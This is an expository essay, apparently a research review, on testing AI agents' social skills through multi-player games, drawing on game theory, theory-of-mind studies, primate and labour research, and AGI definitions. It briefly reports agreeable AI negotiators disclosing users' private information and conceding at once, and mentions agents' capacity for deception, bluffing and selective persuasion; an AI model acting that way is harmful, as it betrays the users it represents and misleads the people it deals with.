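# Evaluating the Social Skills of AI Agents in Multi-Player Simulations

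## What it means to test an agent's social skills

Social skills are learned abilities to reach goals that depend on what other people think, want and do. Examples include bargaining over a price, teaching, keeping a secret and getting a committee to agree. AI developers have a practical reason to measure these skills in their systems. Programs built on language models (systems that learn from large amounts of text to produce text) now arrange meetings, compare offers and haggle over prices for their users. The other party may be a person or another program, and its interests often differ from the user's.

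In most tests of AI systems, the system works alone on a question, a puzzle or a piece of software to repair. *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments* (2012) proposed an intelligence test that includes other agents. An interview is not a test of this kind, because the interviewer asks the questions from outside the test. Researchers have since built many tests that include other agents, but they still disagree about what the scores mean, partly because social intelligence remains poorly defined for humans as well as machines, as Shoresh, Kraus and Loewenstein observe in *Communicate-Predict-Act* (2026).

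### One chore list, three kinds of flatmate

A test might involve three flatmates, Ada, Ben and Carla, who have to decide who cleans the bathroom, who cleans the kitchen and who takes out the bins. Ben hates cleaning the bathroom. Carla works late on Tuesdays, when the bins go out, but has not told anyone. An AI system plays Ada, and the tester wants to know how well it can reach an agreement that suits Ada and that the others will stick to.

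Suppose Ben and Carla exist only in a fixed transcript. The system reads the conversation so far and answers a question about it, such as which chore Ben wants to avoid or what Ada should say next. A grader compares the answer with a key. This test is easy to run and anyone can repeat it, but nothing the system writes reaches Ben or Carla, so a tactless suggestion or a wrong guess about Carla has no consequences for Ada.

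Ben and Carla could be scripted programs, which reply by rules that the test's author wrote beforehand. Ben might accept any plan that spares him the bathroom, and Carla might object twice and then give in. *SocialAI* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2021) uses scripted characters of this general kind in small grid worlds built for agents that learn by trial and error. Examiners have also used the method on people. According to the OECD's *How does PISA measure students’ ability to collaborate?* (2017), around 125,000 students in 52 countries and economies solved problems in teams whose other members were computer simulations. Whatever a student replied, the simulated teammates brought the problem back to the same state, so that every student faced the same decisions. This makes the marking fair but the teamwork rather unnatural, because nobody can permanently lose a teammate's trust if the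 next scene starts from the same place regardless of what they did.

With independent players, Ben and Carla each have their own aims and private information, and choose their own actions. Carla may ask for a different chore, or agree to take out the bins and then forget. Ben may make a side deal with her, and both may remember that Ada skipped the kitchen last week. An offer that persuades one player in Ben's role can annoy another, so the system has to find out what these particular flatmates want while its own actions change what they do next. This realism also makes failures harder to attribute, because when the bathroom stays dirty, the fault may lie with Ada's player or with Ben's.

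### The working parts

An agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. The evaluated agent is the one whose skill the tester wants to measure, here whatever plays Ada. Its co-players are the other participants who decide for themselves. A co-player can be a program, a language model or a person. A script that gives the same reply to everything barely counts as one, and there are many cases in between.

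The environment is the simulated flat and its rules. It maintains the true state of the flat, determines which actions are legal and calculates their results. An observation is the part of that state that one participant sees. For example, Ada sees Ben's message to the group but not his note to Carla. An action may be a message, a vote or an hour of cleaning. A reward is a number that represents how well things have gone for one participant.

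*From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (Hua, Huang and colleagues at Microsoft Research, 2026) draws these boundaries clearly in software for training negotiators. The environment treats each participant as a black box that takes in a context and a list of permitted actions and returns one action. The participant can be a language model, a scripted program or a human at a screen. The environment also separates an action from its effect. In a game with voting, a vote is one player's action, while the elimination that follows depends on everybody's votes. Likewise, Ada can propose a sensible rota and still have to clean the bathroom, because the outcome also depends on what the others do.

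A language model needs other software, called a harness, to play a game. The harness passes observations to the model, turns its output into actions, and supplies any record of past events. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *AI GameStore*, used a harness to let models play 100 games adapted from popular phone and computer titles. It pauses the game every second and sends the model recent screenshots and the model's own notes. The model returns five lists of key presses, one for each fifth of a second of play. A model's score therefore depends partly on its harness. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, compare crediting the model for the harness's help to deciding that a person has become more intelligent because they were given a calculator. They still recommend evaluating the whole system, because results from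 the model alone would not represent the system in use.

### Shared and opposed interests

The difficulty of the chore problem depends on how well the flatmates' interests align. In a cooperative game, the players share the same rewards, as when all three flatmates lose their deposit unless the flat is clean by noon. In a competitive game, one player gains when another loses, and the game is zero-sum if the gains and losses always cancel out. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests*, point out that players can still cooperate in a zero-sum game with three or more players, because two of them can combine against another.

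Most situations in life fall in between. They are mixed-motive games, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. *Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021), a set of multi-player test games, gives the example of self-driving cars. Each car has an incentive to deliver its own passenger as fast as possible, but if every car acts on it, the resulting congestion slows them all down.

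The prisoner's dilemma is the standard small model of this conflict. Say Carla has moved out, and each week Ada and Ben separately choose whether to clean or shirk. The numbers are points, and higher is better.

| | Ben cleans | Ben shirks |
|---|---|---|
| **Ada cleans** | Ada 3, Ben 3 | Ada 0, Ben 5 |
| **Ada shirks** | Ada 5, Ben 0 | Ada 1, Ben 1 |

If Ben cleans, Ada gets 5 points by shirking and 3 by cleaning. If Ben shirks, she gets 1 by shirking and 0 by cleaning. So in a single week she gets more points by shirking whatever Ben does, and the same is true for him. But if both shirk for this reason, they get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cleaning.

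When the game lasts ten weeks, the choice of co-player starts to matter a great deal. If Ben cleans in the first week and then copies whatever Ada did the week before, Ada earns 30 points by always cleaning. If she always shirks, she earns 5 points in the first week and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14. But if Ben never cleans, Ada earns nothing by always cleaning and 10 points by always shirking. Which of Ada's two strategies scores higher therefore depends on how Ben plays.

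A score in a multi-player test means little unless one knows who else was playing. He, Zhou and Sap (2026) therefore ran a tournament in *SocialGym*, a collection of 22 social games that includes the prisoner's dilemma. Each of ten language models played with a balanced set of the others. No model came out best in every game. The smallest, Qwen3-1.7B, finished last overall but first in three games, including one that involves bluffing a customs inspector.

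### Knowing, behaving well and being sociable

People use "socially skilled" to mean at least three things: knowing a lot about social situations, handling them effectively, or being friendly. A test of one is misleading if its results are presented as a measure of another, and this mistake is easy to make with AI systems.

A model can predict what another player will do and still fail to act on that prediction, as an experiment by Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) showed in *Position*. Language models played 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that made the same move every time. A win added 1 point and a loss subtracted 1, so a player who noticed the pattern could average close to 1 point a round. Llama-2 70B predicted the opponent's next move correctly 96.8% of the time, but its score was 0.97 points a round below the best possible, which is about what random play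 would achieve. Acting on its own predictions would have reduced the shortfall to 0.05 points. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls this failure the "knowing-doing gap". The models in the experiment are now old, and the size of the gap may well have changed.

Theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend, involves both sides of this distinction. Riemer and colleagues call predicting other agents "literal" theory of mind and adapting one's behavior to them "functional" theory of mind. They object that most tests measure only the literal kind, leaving readers to assume that an agent also has the functional kind.

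Sociability is a matter of temperament and differs from social skill. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo count an agent as socially intelligent if it performs better in a social environment, and they exclude one that is very sociable but performs poorly. Psychologists make a similar distinction for people. *Predicting Actual Social Skill Expression from Personality and Skill Self-Concepts* (Breil, Mielke and colleagues, 2022) treats personality as what someone tends to do and skill as what they can do when the situation calls for it. In the study, 137 first-year medical students completed questionnaires, then took part in five-minute role-plays with professional actors while trained observers watched through one-way mirrors. The students' self-descriptions were related to the observers' ratings for assertiveness, but not significantly for getting along with people or staying calm. The exercises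 were short, took place at a single medical school and included only one role-play per skill, but the results offer little support for measuring social skill by asking people about it.

Friendliness can make AI agents less effective. Hua and colleagues found that helpful, agreeable models made poor representatives because they disclosed their user's private information unprompted and conceded at the first sign of resistance. Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, in which an assistant negotiates meeting times and prices with another agent, shows the consequences. The assistants almost always reached a deal, so a test that checked only for a deal would have given them a nearly perfect score. But in the price negotiations, all four models got almost none of the value being divided, and the seller took the rest.

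"Behaving well" here means behaving effectively, not necessarily ethically. Burnell and colleagues' list of social skills includes cooperation and negotiation, but also deception and persuasion, which they note could both count as harmful. They also distinguish what a system can do from what it tends to do. An agent that can bluff may never do so, and a tester who wants to know whether it will has to measure that too.

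### The argument in four premises

With these terms in place, the case for multi-player testing runs as follows.

1. Many of the skills that people rely on are social. They depend on other people who have aims of their own.
2. Social skills show only in interaction. Written answers and solitary tasks do not reveal whether an agent has them.
3. A test of social skill therefore needs co-players who decide independently.
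4. Most existing environments supply such co-players badly or not at all.

If all four hold, anyone who wants to test agents for social skills has to build better multi-player environments first.

Premise 1 is the least controversial, and the evidence for it is in the next section. It is still unclear how far social skill is separate from general intelligence. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo think the answer depends on which environments and which other agents the tester chooses.

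The word "only" makes Premise 2 too strong. He and colleagues compared how ten models ranked in their tournament with how they ranked on two multiple-choice tests of theory of mind. For games with secret roles, such as Werewolf, the rankings agreed closely, with correlations of 0.90 and 0.87, where 1 means an identical order. For games about dividing resources, the correlations were −0.09 and 0.41. Tests of general knowledge and reasoning also correlated with the secret-role rankings, at 0.81 and 0.76, so the close agreement may just mean that stronger models did better at both. A weaker version of the premise still holds, which is that written tests miss some social skills, and nobody can tell which ones without running the interactive test too.

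The sharpest dispute is over premise 3. The OECD chose simulated teammates so that no student's mark would depend on a partner's performance. In *The assessment of collaborative problem solving in PISA 2015*, Herborn, Stadler and colleagues (2020) report a comparison of simulated teammates with real students. Among 386 students, performance did not differ significantly between the two kinds of partner, though students took more actions when working with a human. This is weak evidence against the premise, because the human partners could only pick their replies from a prepared list, which removes much of what makes a partner independent. The OECD also describes a freer comparison, in which some students went on to work face to face with another person. Their results with the computer predicted their results with the human moderately well. Scripted partners evidently capture part of the skill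 in schoolchildren, but these studies did not cover the different case of an AI system that has learned to exploit a script.

Premise 4 was easier to defend a few years ago. Multi-player tests now exist, though the supply is uneven. Leibo and colleagues offered 21 multi-player games and more than 85 test scenarios in 2021, and 16 of the 22 games in SocialGym take more than two players. But *From Vision to Interaction* (2026) finds that many tests of social intelligence still leave the agent a passive observer, and Ying and colleagues say their platform lacks games with sophisticated multi-agent reasoning. Of the eight earlier game-based tests that He and colleagues reviewed, the one with the most games for more than two players had eleven, and players could talk to one another in only five of those. Microsoft limits its test to two parties and leaves group scheduling and multi-party negotiation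 to future work.

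## The case that many human skills are social

The evidence for premise 1, that many human skills are social, comes from studies of children and apes, how know-how passes between people, pay, and teams. It covers both how people acquire skills and how they use them. The evidence about use is more directly relevant to testing, because people can often use a skill alone even if they learned it from others.

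### Toddlers and apes

Human brains are roughly three times as large as those of the other great apes, so human abilities may come from greater general intelligence, with better memory, faster learning and longer-range planning. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested a rival explanation, that humans evolved special skills for communicating with others, learning from them and inferring what they are thinking, and that children use these skills to learn the rest of their culture's knowledge. If humans simply have more general intelligence, young children should beat apes on every kind of task, whereas the rival explanation predicts an age before schooling when children are ahead only on social tasks.

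The researchers gave the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees in African sanctuaries and 32 orangutans in an Indonesian care center. Ten tasks were physical, such as tracking a hidden reward as it moved or using a stick to reach one. The other six were social, such as trying to solve a problem after watching someone solve it, or working out what a person was trying and failing to do. The table gives the percentage of correct responses.

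| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical tasks overall** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causality | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| **Social tasks overall** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Social learning | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Theory of mind | 65 | 40 | 36 |

Children and chimpanzees tied on the physical tasks, while on the social tasks the children scored about twice as high as either ape species. But the social score averages three scales, and about two-thirds of the children's lead over the chimpanzees comes from one of them, social learning, which was a single task with three trials. Results also differed widely between physical tasks. Chimpanzees used a stick to get the reward 74% of the time and children only 23%, but children were better at inferring from a noise or a shape where a reward was hidden. Herrmann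 and colleagues concede that humans may therefore specialize in understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, object that the children and apes differed in much more than species. The children were two years old, while the apes were between 3 and 21. The children had grown up among people who often point at things, while most of the apes in such studies have lived in institutions. Recruitment, procedures and surroundings also differed. Leavens re-examined an earlier study in which children had outdone apes at using a pointing gesture to find hidden objects. He found that the only two apes raised in a human cultural environment had done about as well as the children.

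Cages or discomfort explain the result poorly, because they should have lowered the apes' scores on the physical tasks too, and the chimpanzees matched the children there. Experience with human gestures is much harder to dismiss, because it would help mainly on the social tasks. Herrmann and colleagues' apes had grown up in close contact with human carers, but that is very different from growing up in a family.

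The tests may also be rather blunt. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave them to 18 macaques and baboons, whose results were largely comparable to the apes'. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that even ravens performed about as well as great apes on physical and social tests. If a macaque scores about as well as a chimpanzee, species with equal scores can still differ in ability, and the tie between toddlers and chimpanzees on physical tasks is weaker evidence of equal ability than it seems.

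It is still hard to dispute that, by the age of two and a half, children raised among people are far better than these apes at learning from people. Primatologists care whether this is due to evolution or upbringing, but Premise 1 can hold either way.

### Learning from other people

The psychologist Michael Tomasello (2007), a co-author of the ape study, argues that human thinking stands out because people can learn through others and collaborate with them, not because they have more individual brainpower. Children learn language in conversation, practical skills alongside experts and, in many cultures, reading and mathematics at school. Herrmann and colleagues suppose that a child who grew up outside any human culture would develop few distinctively human cognitive skills.

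Accidents sometimes show what adults can do without such help. *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, recounts several cases of stranded European explorers. In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food in the Australian interior, where the local Yandruwandha people lived partly on a fern called nardoo. The explorers ate nardoo without the full local preparation that makes it safe, and both died. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. The explorers' intelligence was little use without a preparation method that other people had worked out over generations.

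Teaching is also a social skill, since a good teacher has to notice what the learner does not yet know. It may be rare outside our species. According to *Postnatal dependency as the foundation of social learning in humans*, there is little evidence of explicit teaching in apes, and adults mostly just tolerate a youngster who watches them. The late primatologist Christophe Boesch, whose criticism appears in *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars*, complained of a double standard in such comparisons, in which researchers demand proof that apes pass on their customs by imitation or teaching but take it for granted in humans.

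This evidence strongly supports the claim that people learn their skills from one another, but it is weaker support for the claim that the skills themselves are social. Someone who has learned to prepare nardoo can do it alone, and language models have absorbed a great deal of human know-how from text without watching or questioning anyone. A developer can test whether a model can follow a recipe without a second player, but needs one to test whether the model can teach the recipe to a confused beginner or get it from a cook who wants to keep it secret.

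### Social skills at work

The best-known labor economics paper on this subject is David Deming's *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market* (2017). It uses a US government database of occupations to rate how much coordination, negotiation, persuasion and social perceptiveness each job requires. Between 1980 and 2012, jobs with high levels of social interaction grew by nearly 12 percentage points as a share of the US labor force, while jobs that required a lot of mathematics but little interaction shrank by 3.3 points. Employment and wages grew especially strongly in jobs that required a lot of both mathematics and social interaction.

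Deming explains the pattern with a model of teamwork. If one worker is better at writing software and another at designing it, they produce more when each specializes and they trade tasks. But trading takes time, because they have to explain things, schedule work and settle disagreements. Social skills are valuable in this model because they reduce that time and let people make better use of their other skills, which would explain why employers want social skills together with mathematics.

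Deming also compared two groups of young Americans that government surveys had followed from 1979 and 1997, and found that social skills paid much better in the 2000s than in the 1980s and 1990s. This evidence is weaker because the surveys had no test of social skill, so Deming relied on indicators such as how sociable people said they were and whether they had joined clubs and sports teams. Those measure sociability at least as much as skill, and self-descriptions were a poor guide to behavior in the medical students' role-plays described earlier. The figures on occupations, which avoid this problem, show that a large and growing share of paid work involved dealing with other people, at least up to 2012.

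### The dispute over collective intelligence

If social skills let people combine their abilities, groups whose members have better social skills should do better. Research on this question began with an analogy to individual intelligence. In 1904, Charles Spearman showed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Factor analysis is a statistical method for finding a few hidden quantities that could explain such correlations. When individuals take a range of mental tests, the first factor usually accounts for 30–50% of the variation in their scores. Psychologists call this factor *g*, or general intelligence.

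Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, looked for a general intelligence factor in groups. In their first study, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours solving visual puzzles, brainstorming, making moral judgments, planning a shopping trip with limited resources and typing together. One factor, which the researchers called *c*, accounted for 43% of the variation in the groups' scores, and the next for only 18%. Each group then played checkers against a computer. The *c* score correlated with the result at 0.52, while the correlation for the members' average intelligence was only 0.18 and not statistically significant. A second study of 152 groups also found a single dominant factor.

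Across both studies, a group's *c* correlated weakly with its members' average intelligence (0.15). It was higher in groups whose members were better at guessing people's feelings from photographs of their eyes (0.26), and lower in groups where a few people did most of the talking (−0.41). Groups with more women also had a higher *c*, largely because the women scored higher on the eyes test. Group cohesion, motivation and satisfaction did not predict *c*.

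These results have been influential, but later studies have challenged some of them. In *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (2021), Riedl and colleagues pooled 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and found strong support for a single factor. But Rowe, Hattie and Munro point out in *High-performing teams* (2024) that all 22 studies came from the same research team and used its own set of tests, and that most studies with other tests reached different conclusions. In their own experiment, with only 29 groups of students, two factors fitted the data better than one. An earlier meta-analysis, Rowe, Hattie and Hester's *g versus c* (2021), found an average correlation of 0.26 between *c* and performance on further group tasks, half of what Woolley and colleagues had found for checkers.

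Whether *c* differs from the intelligence of the members is even more disputed. Rowe, Hattie and Munro cite experiments by Bates and Gupta in which the members' average IQ accounted for around 80% of the differences between groups. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* (Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.65 between the members' intelligence and the pair's collective score in 105 pairs of Australian students. But Blanchard and colleagues used problems with one correct answer, and drew the individual test and part of the pair test from the same set of puzzles, which favors individual intelligence. Woolley and colleagues included bargaining and brainstorming, where intelligence may matter less.

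The social part of the original finding has only partly held up. Bates and Gupta found no significant effect of social sensitivity, equal turn-taking or the share of women. The eyes test is also a doubtful measure, partly because it rewards a good vocabulary. Blanchard and colleagues replaced it with composite photographs, in which the top and bottom halves of a face show different emotions. Contrary to their prediction, pairs who read these emotions better scored higher even after accounting for intelligence, confidence and personality. The effect was smaller than that of intelligence, and they found no such effect for equal turn-taking.

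There is fair evidence that perceiving other people's feelings helps a group, even on puzzles, but much weaker evidence that groups have a general intelligence, *c*. Because *c* is a property of a group rather than a person, researchers have to move people between randomly assigned teams to estimate each person's contribution. A later section describes this method.

### General intelligence applied to people

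The opposing view is that social skill is general intelligence applied to people. Someone who reasons well, remembers well and learns quickly should also be good at working out what a customer wants. If so, premise 1 could be true without justifying special tests of social skill, because good tests of reasoning and memory would also measure social ability.

Psychologists have argued about this for a century. In 1920 Edward Thorndike divided intelligence into abstract, mechanical and social kinds, and described the social kind as the ability to understand and manage people and "to act wisely in human relations". He expected it to be hard to test because people can only show it when they have other people to respond to and time to adapt to them, and he wrote that a testing laboratory provides neither. His argument is more or less premise 3.

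His successors mostly tried pencil-and-paper tests anyway. The George Washington Social Intelligence Test, from the 1920s, included questions about sensible behavior in social situations and the mental states behind quotations. When Thorndike's son Robert and Saul Stein reviewed the evidence in 1937, they concluded that the test mainly measured skill with words and ideas, which hid any differences in social intelligence. David Wechsler, who designed the most widely used adult intelligence tests, called social intelligence just general intelligence applied to social situations. In 1960 Lee Cronbach, a leading authority on testing, judged that social intelligence was still undefined and unmeasured after fifty years of intermittent work.

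These tests may have failed because there was no separate social ability to find, or because any written test turns into a test of reading. Martin Ford and Marie Tisak's *A Further Search for Social Intelligence* (1983) favors the second explanation. It compared the grades and test scores of more than 600 high school students with measures of how effectively they behaved with others, including peer and teacher ratings and an interview. The social measures clustered separately from the academic ones and were better at predicting how well students handled the interview. A teacher may rate likable students highly on everything, but that would make social and academic ability look more alike.

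More recent work suggests that both camps are partly right. Carolyn MacCann and colleagues (2014) tested 688 college students and found that skill at perceiving, understanding and managing emotions fits into the structure of intelligence as one of several broad abilities, distinct from the others but correlated with them through *g*. Tomasello and Moll (2010) report that no general factor emerged from the ape study's data, and take this as evidence against the idea that humans just have more "cerebral horsepower". Their argument is weaker because several of the tasks had very few trials, and scores that noisy can hide a real correlation.

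Even if people's general ability predicts their social ability tolerably well, the same inference isn't safe for language models, because their abilities can be so uneven. People who are good at mathematics also tend to have functioning memories, social lives and years of practice at getting along with others. A language model can be good at mathematics without having any of these. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, full marks for mathematics and zero for storing new long-term memories.

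### Social ability in definitions of general AI

Any definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities, has to specify which abilities count, and therefore whether social skills do. Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI that matches the breadth and level of a well-educated adult's abilities. Their score gives 10% to each of ten domains, none of them social: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, memory retrieval, vision, hearing and speed.

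Theory of mind is the closest thing to a social ability with its own score. It is one of five parts of on-the-spot reasoning and is worth 2% of the total. In the sample question, Mary picks up a can of Pringles with moldy chips inside, and the system has to say whether she is likely to know about the mold. GPT-4 scored 0% and GPT-5 scored the full 2%. Hendrycks and colleagues write that interpersonal skills are spread across the domains, with empathy under common sense and the recognition of facial emotions under vision. This is close to Wechsler's position, with the social part of intelligence divided among the other parts.

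The list leaves out interaction. It includes natural conversation, but only in the sense of speaking without long delays or too many interruptions. One sample question tests how fluently the system produces ideas by asking for ways to get a reluctant child to go to school, but no child responds to those ideas. A system could score 100% on these tasks without being tested on whether it can bargain, keep a promise or work in a team.

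The omission comes from the theory behind the definition. Hendrycks and colleagues started from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built over more than a century by factor analysis of test scores. Kevin McGrew, one of the theory's main developers and a co-author of the definition, drew up a list of 16 broad abilities that appears in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026). The list includes smell and touch but no social abilities. But factor analysis can only find abilities that somebody has tested, and the main intelligence tests examine one person at a time, so the lack of a social factor in their data is weak evidence that no such ability exists.

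The Google DeepMind framework by Burnell and colleagues includes social cognition as one of ten faculties. Eight are building blocks, such as perception, memory and reasoning. The other two, social cognition and problem solving, are "composite" faculties, which draw on several building blocks at once. This is a compromise between the views of Thorndike and Wechsler. Under this framework, social ability may consist entirely of other abilities, but it still needs a separate test because a system can have all of those abilities and combine them badly. The framework divides social cognition into theory of mind, the reading of social cues such as tone of voice, and social skills such as negotiation.

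The framework gives less detail on how to test any of this. Burnell and colleagues want each task to isolate a particular ability, and a representative sample of adults to do the same tasks under the same conditions. Both requirements are hard to meet for negotiation, which mixes many abilities and goes differently with every partner. They list social cognition among the areas where existing tests leave large gaps. In the March 2026 announcement of Google's $200,000 competition for new tests, they named it as one of the five faculties with the widest gap, along with learning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), attention and executive functions such as planning. They expect a system with poor social understanding to do badly in complex dealings with people, but acknowledge that researchers have yet to establish how weakness in any one faculty affects practical work.

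## What tests without other players leave out

Tests with real co-players are expensive to run and hard to score, because no two games go the same way. Testers therefore often take a simpler approach: they ask an AI system written questions about what people think and want, have one language model write every part in a conversation, or give the system an interactive puzzle to solve alone. Each method measures something useful, but none requires the system to deal with another player who makes its own decisions.

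### Questions about what people believe

The classic written test is the false-belief task, which psychologists devised for children. Sally puts her marble in a basket and leaves, and someone moves it to a box while she is gone. The child is asked where Sally will look for it. The correct answer is the basket, because Sally doesn't know the marble was moved. To answer correctly, a child has to distinguish what Sally believes from what is true, which children begin to do at around age four.

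Early results for language models varied. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) cites one study in which most models in 2023 did worse than children aged 7–10 on some tasks, and another in which GPT-4 came close to adults on harder questions about what one person thinks another believes. But *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) recounts that small changes to a story could make models fail. For example, if the box is made of glass, Sally can see the marble as soon as she returns, so the usual answer is wrong.

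Tests with new and more varied questions also proved much harder. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that GPT-4o scored only slightly above chance on one of them. In *Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?* (2026), most leading models scored close to random at predicting what characters would do based on what those characters knew, and at noticing when characters knew something they could not have learned.

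Better questions still leave two problems. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out that a person or model can answer correctly about Sally by applying a rule such as "people look for things where they last saw them", without considering her beliefs. They also object that the test-taker is only a spectator, as in the version of the chore problem with a fixed transcript.

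### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

Riemer and colleagues measure prediction and adaptation separately. For prediction, they compare the moves a model expects with the moves its partner makes. For adaptation, they calculate regret, which is the points the best possible strategy against this partner would earn minus the points the model earns. The table extends the rock, paper, scissors experiment from the first section, in which the partner makes the same move 100 times in a row.

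| | Correct predictions | Regret per round | Regret per round if it had acted on its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Llama-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-R1, small version | 63.7% | 0.07 | 0.54 |

The weaker models chose the three moves about equally often, which is the safest strategy against an expert but a poor one against someone who always plays rock. Even when told the partner's next move, Llama-3 70B had a regret of 0.24 points a round, three times that of the simple program, which had to learn the move for itself.

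By contrast, the DeepSeek model, which was trained to reason step by step, played as well as the simple program but was much worse than the others at predicting. A test of prediction alone would have ranked it last of the four. However, it did not always adapt well. Its regret at rock, paper, scissors rose to 0.91 points a round against a partner that reacted to its moves.

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) reports a similar gap in three newer models. The models repeatedly chose between two actions against an opponent that picked its action with fixed odds. The researchers trained simple statistical tools to read each model's estimate of those odds from its internal activity. Playing the best reply to that estimate would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. However, the instructions allowed only a one-letter answer, which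 left the models little room to think before acting.

The same study gives a reason to distrust low scores on written tests. In four out of five comparisons, the models' answers were less accurate than what the researchers could read from their internal activity. A model's internal activity may therefore contain more information about its opponent than its answers show.

More advanced models seem to have a different weakness. In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) used a version of hide-and-seek with two hiding places. In each round, the seeker wins a point by choosing the same place as the hider and loses one otherwise, and the hider scores the opposite. The opponents were programs that learn from the other player's moves, and the more sophisticated ones also model how the other player learns. Because the opponents were programs, the researchers could look up exactly what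 each one predicted at any moment.

In 54 decisions from six recorded matches, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 picked the best action 66.7% of the time when it relied on its own estimate of what the opponent expected, and 96.3% of the time when the researchers gave it the correct figure. So GPT-5.4 could use information about an opponent well but had trouble inferring it from the history of play. In a larger set of 24 matches, its estimates of what the opponent expected were less accurate than a constant guess of 50%.

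Xie and colleagues also warn against inferring too much from a good result. If an opponent will probably choose the left-hand place, the seeker should go left whether the probability is 51% or 99%, so a player can win with a very poor estimate. Training on good moves helped a small model adapt to a familiar opponent and play better, but its reports of what that opponent expected were still worse than always answering 50%, so its wins didn't show that it understood the opponent.

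### Written scores and behavior in interaction

Testers could accept these omissions if models that scored high on written tests also tended to do well with other players. In the SocialGym tournament described earlier, high scorers tended to do well in games with secret roles, but much less so in games about dividing resources.

In *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) checked more directly whether techniques that raise scores on written theory-of-mind tests also make models more helpful in conversation. They applied four such techniques, two based on instructions and two on extra training, to GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Most of the users were simulated.

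None of the techniques significantly improved results on tasks with a definite goal, such as mathematics, programming and editing. In emotional support, the best techniques raised GPT-4o's overall score in one set of counseling conversations from 7.37 to 7.58, but both kinds of extra training made Llama's replies worse on ethics. When 100 people chatted with the models and ranked their replies, they showed no significant preference for the improved versions.

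Helping someone with algebra gives a model little chance to use theory of mind, so the lack of improvement there is unsurprising. The small gains in emotional support are stronger evidence against the written tests, because emotional support depends mostly on understanding the other person. Still, both models are old, and the study tested ways of raising written scores rather than existing differences between models.

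### One model writing every part

A language model can also write a whole negotiation by itself, including the other side's replies. This is weak evidence of social skill, because the model has access to what both characters want and controls when each gives in.

*Is this the real life?* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024) measured how much difference this makes. The study used Sotopia, a collection of role-playing scenarios in which two characters have private goals. In one scenario, somebody is selling an antique chair for $100 and a visitor wants to pay $80. The study compared three setups. In the first, one model wrote the entire conversation. In the second, two separate agents played the characters, each knowing only its own goal and secrets. In the third, the two agents could also see each other's goals and secrets. GPT-4 graded how well the characters achieved their goals, from 0 to 10.

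GPT-3.5 scored 8.44 when it wrote the whole conversation alone, 7.45 with separate agents that could see everything, and 6.95 with separate agents that could not. Mixtral scored 8.40, 8.30 and 7.49 in the same three setups. In bargaining scenarios, the characters reached a deal 94% of the time when they had a single writer, but 30% of the time when they were separate agents with private goals.

In another scenario, two strangers at a party try to find out whether they have a friend in common. The sole writer could see both lists of friends and tended to have one character ask about the right person almost at once. On average, the mutual friend's name first came up 13% of the way through the conversation, compared with 39% for separate agents.

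Zhou and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 on 1,252 conversations that a single model had written. Afterward, separate agents sounded more natural and reached deals 93% of the time, but they hardly improved at finding the mutual friend. They had apparently learned the agreeable manner of the scripts and a strategy that works only for someone who has already seen both lists of friends.

This matters when reading other people's results, because researchers do not always report which method they used. Zhou and colleagues had to search the code of *Generative Agents*, a well-known 2023 simulation of a small town, to learn that an early version had used a single writer for its conversations.

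GPT-3.5 and Mixtral are long out of date. Moore and colleagues offer the nearest comparison for a newer model, OpenAI's o3 from April 2025. They compared persuaders that know the other party's mind with persuaders that have to find out, though they did not use a single writer.

In the game, a persuader tries to get a target to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as the safety of AI and the speed of its development, making nine facts in all. The persuader knows all nine, but the target doesn't know four of them. Learning two particular facts will lead the target to choose the persuader's proposal, but if it learns everything, it will prefer a different one. The persuader therefore has to find out what the target knows and wants, then reveal the right facts and withhold the rest.

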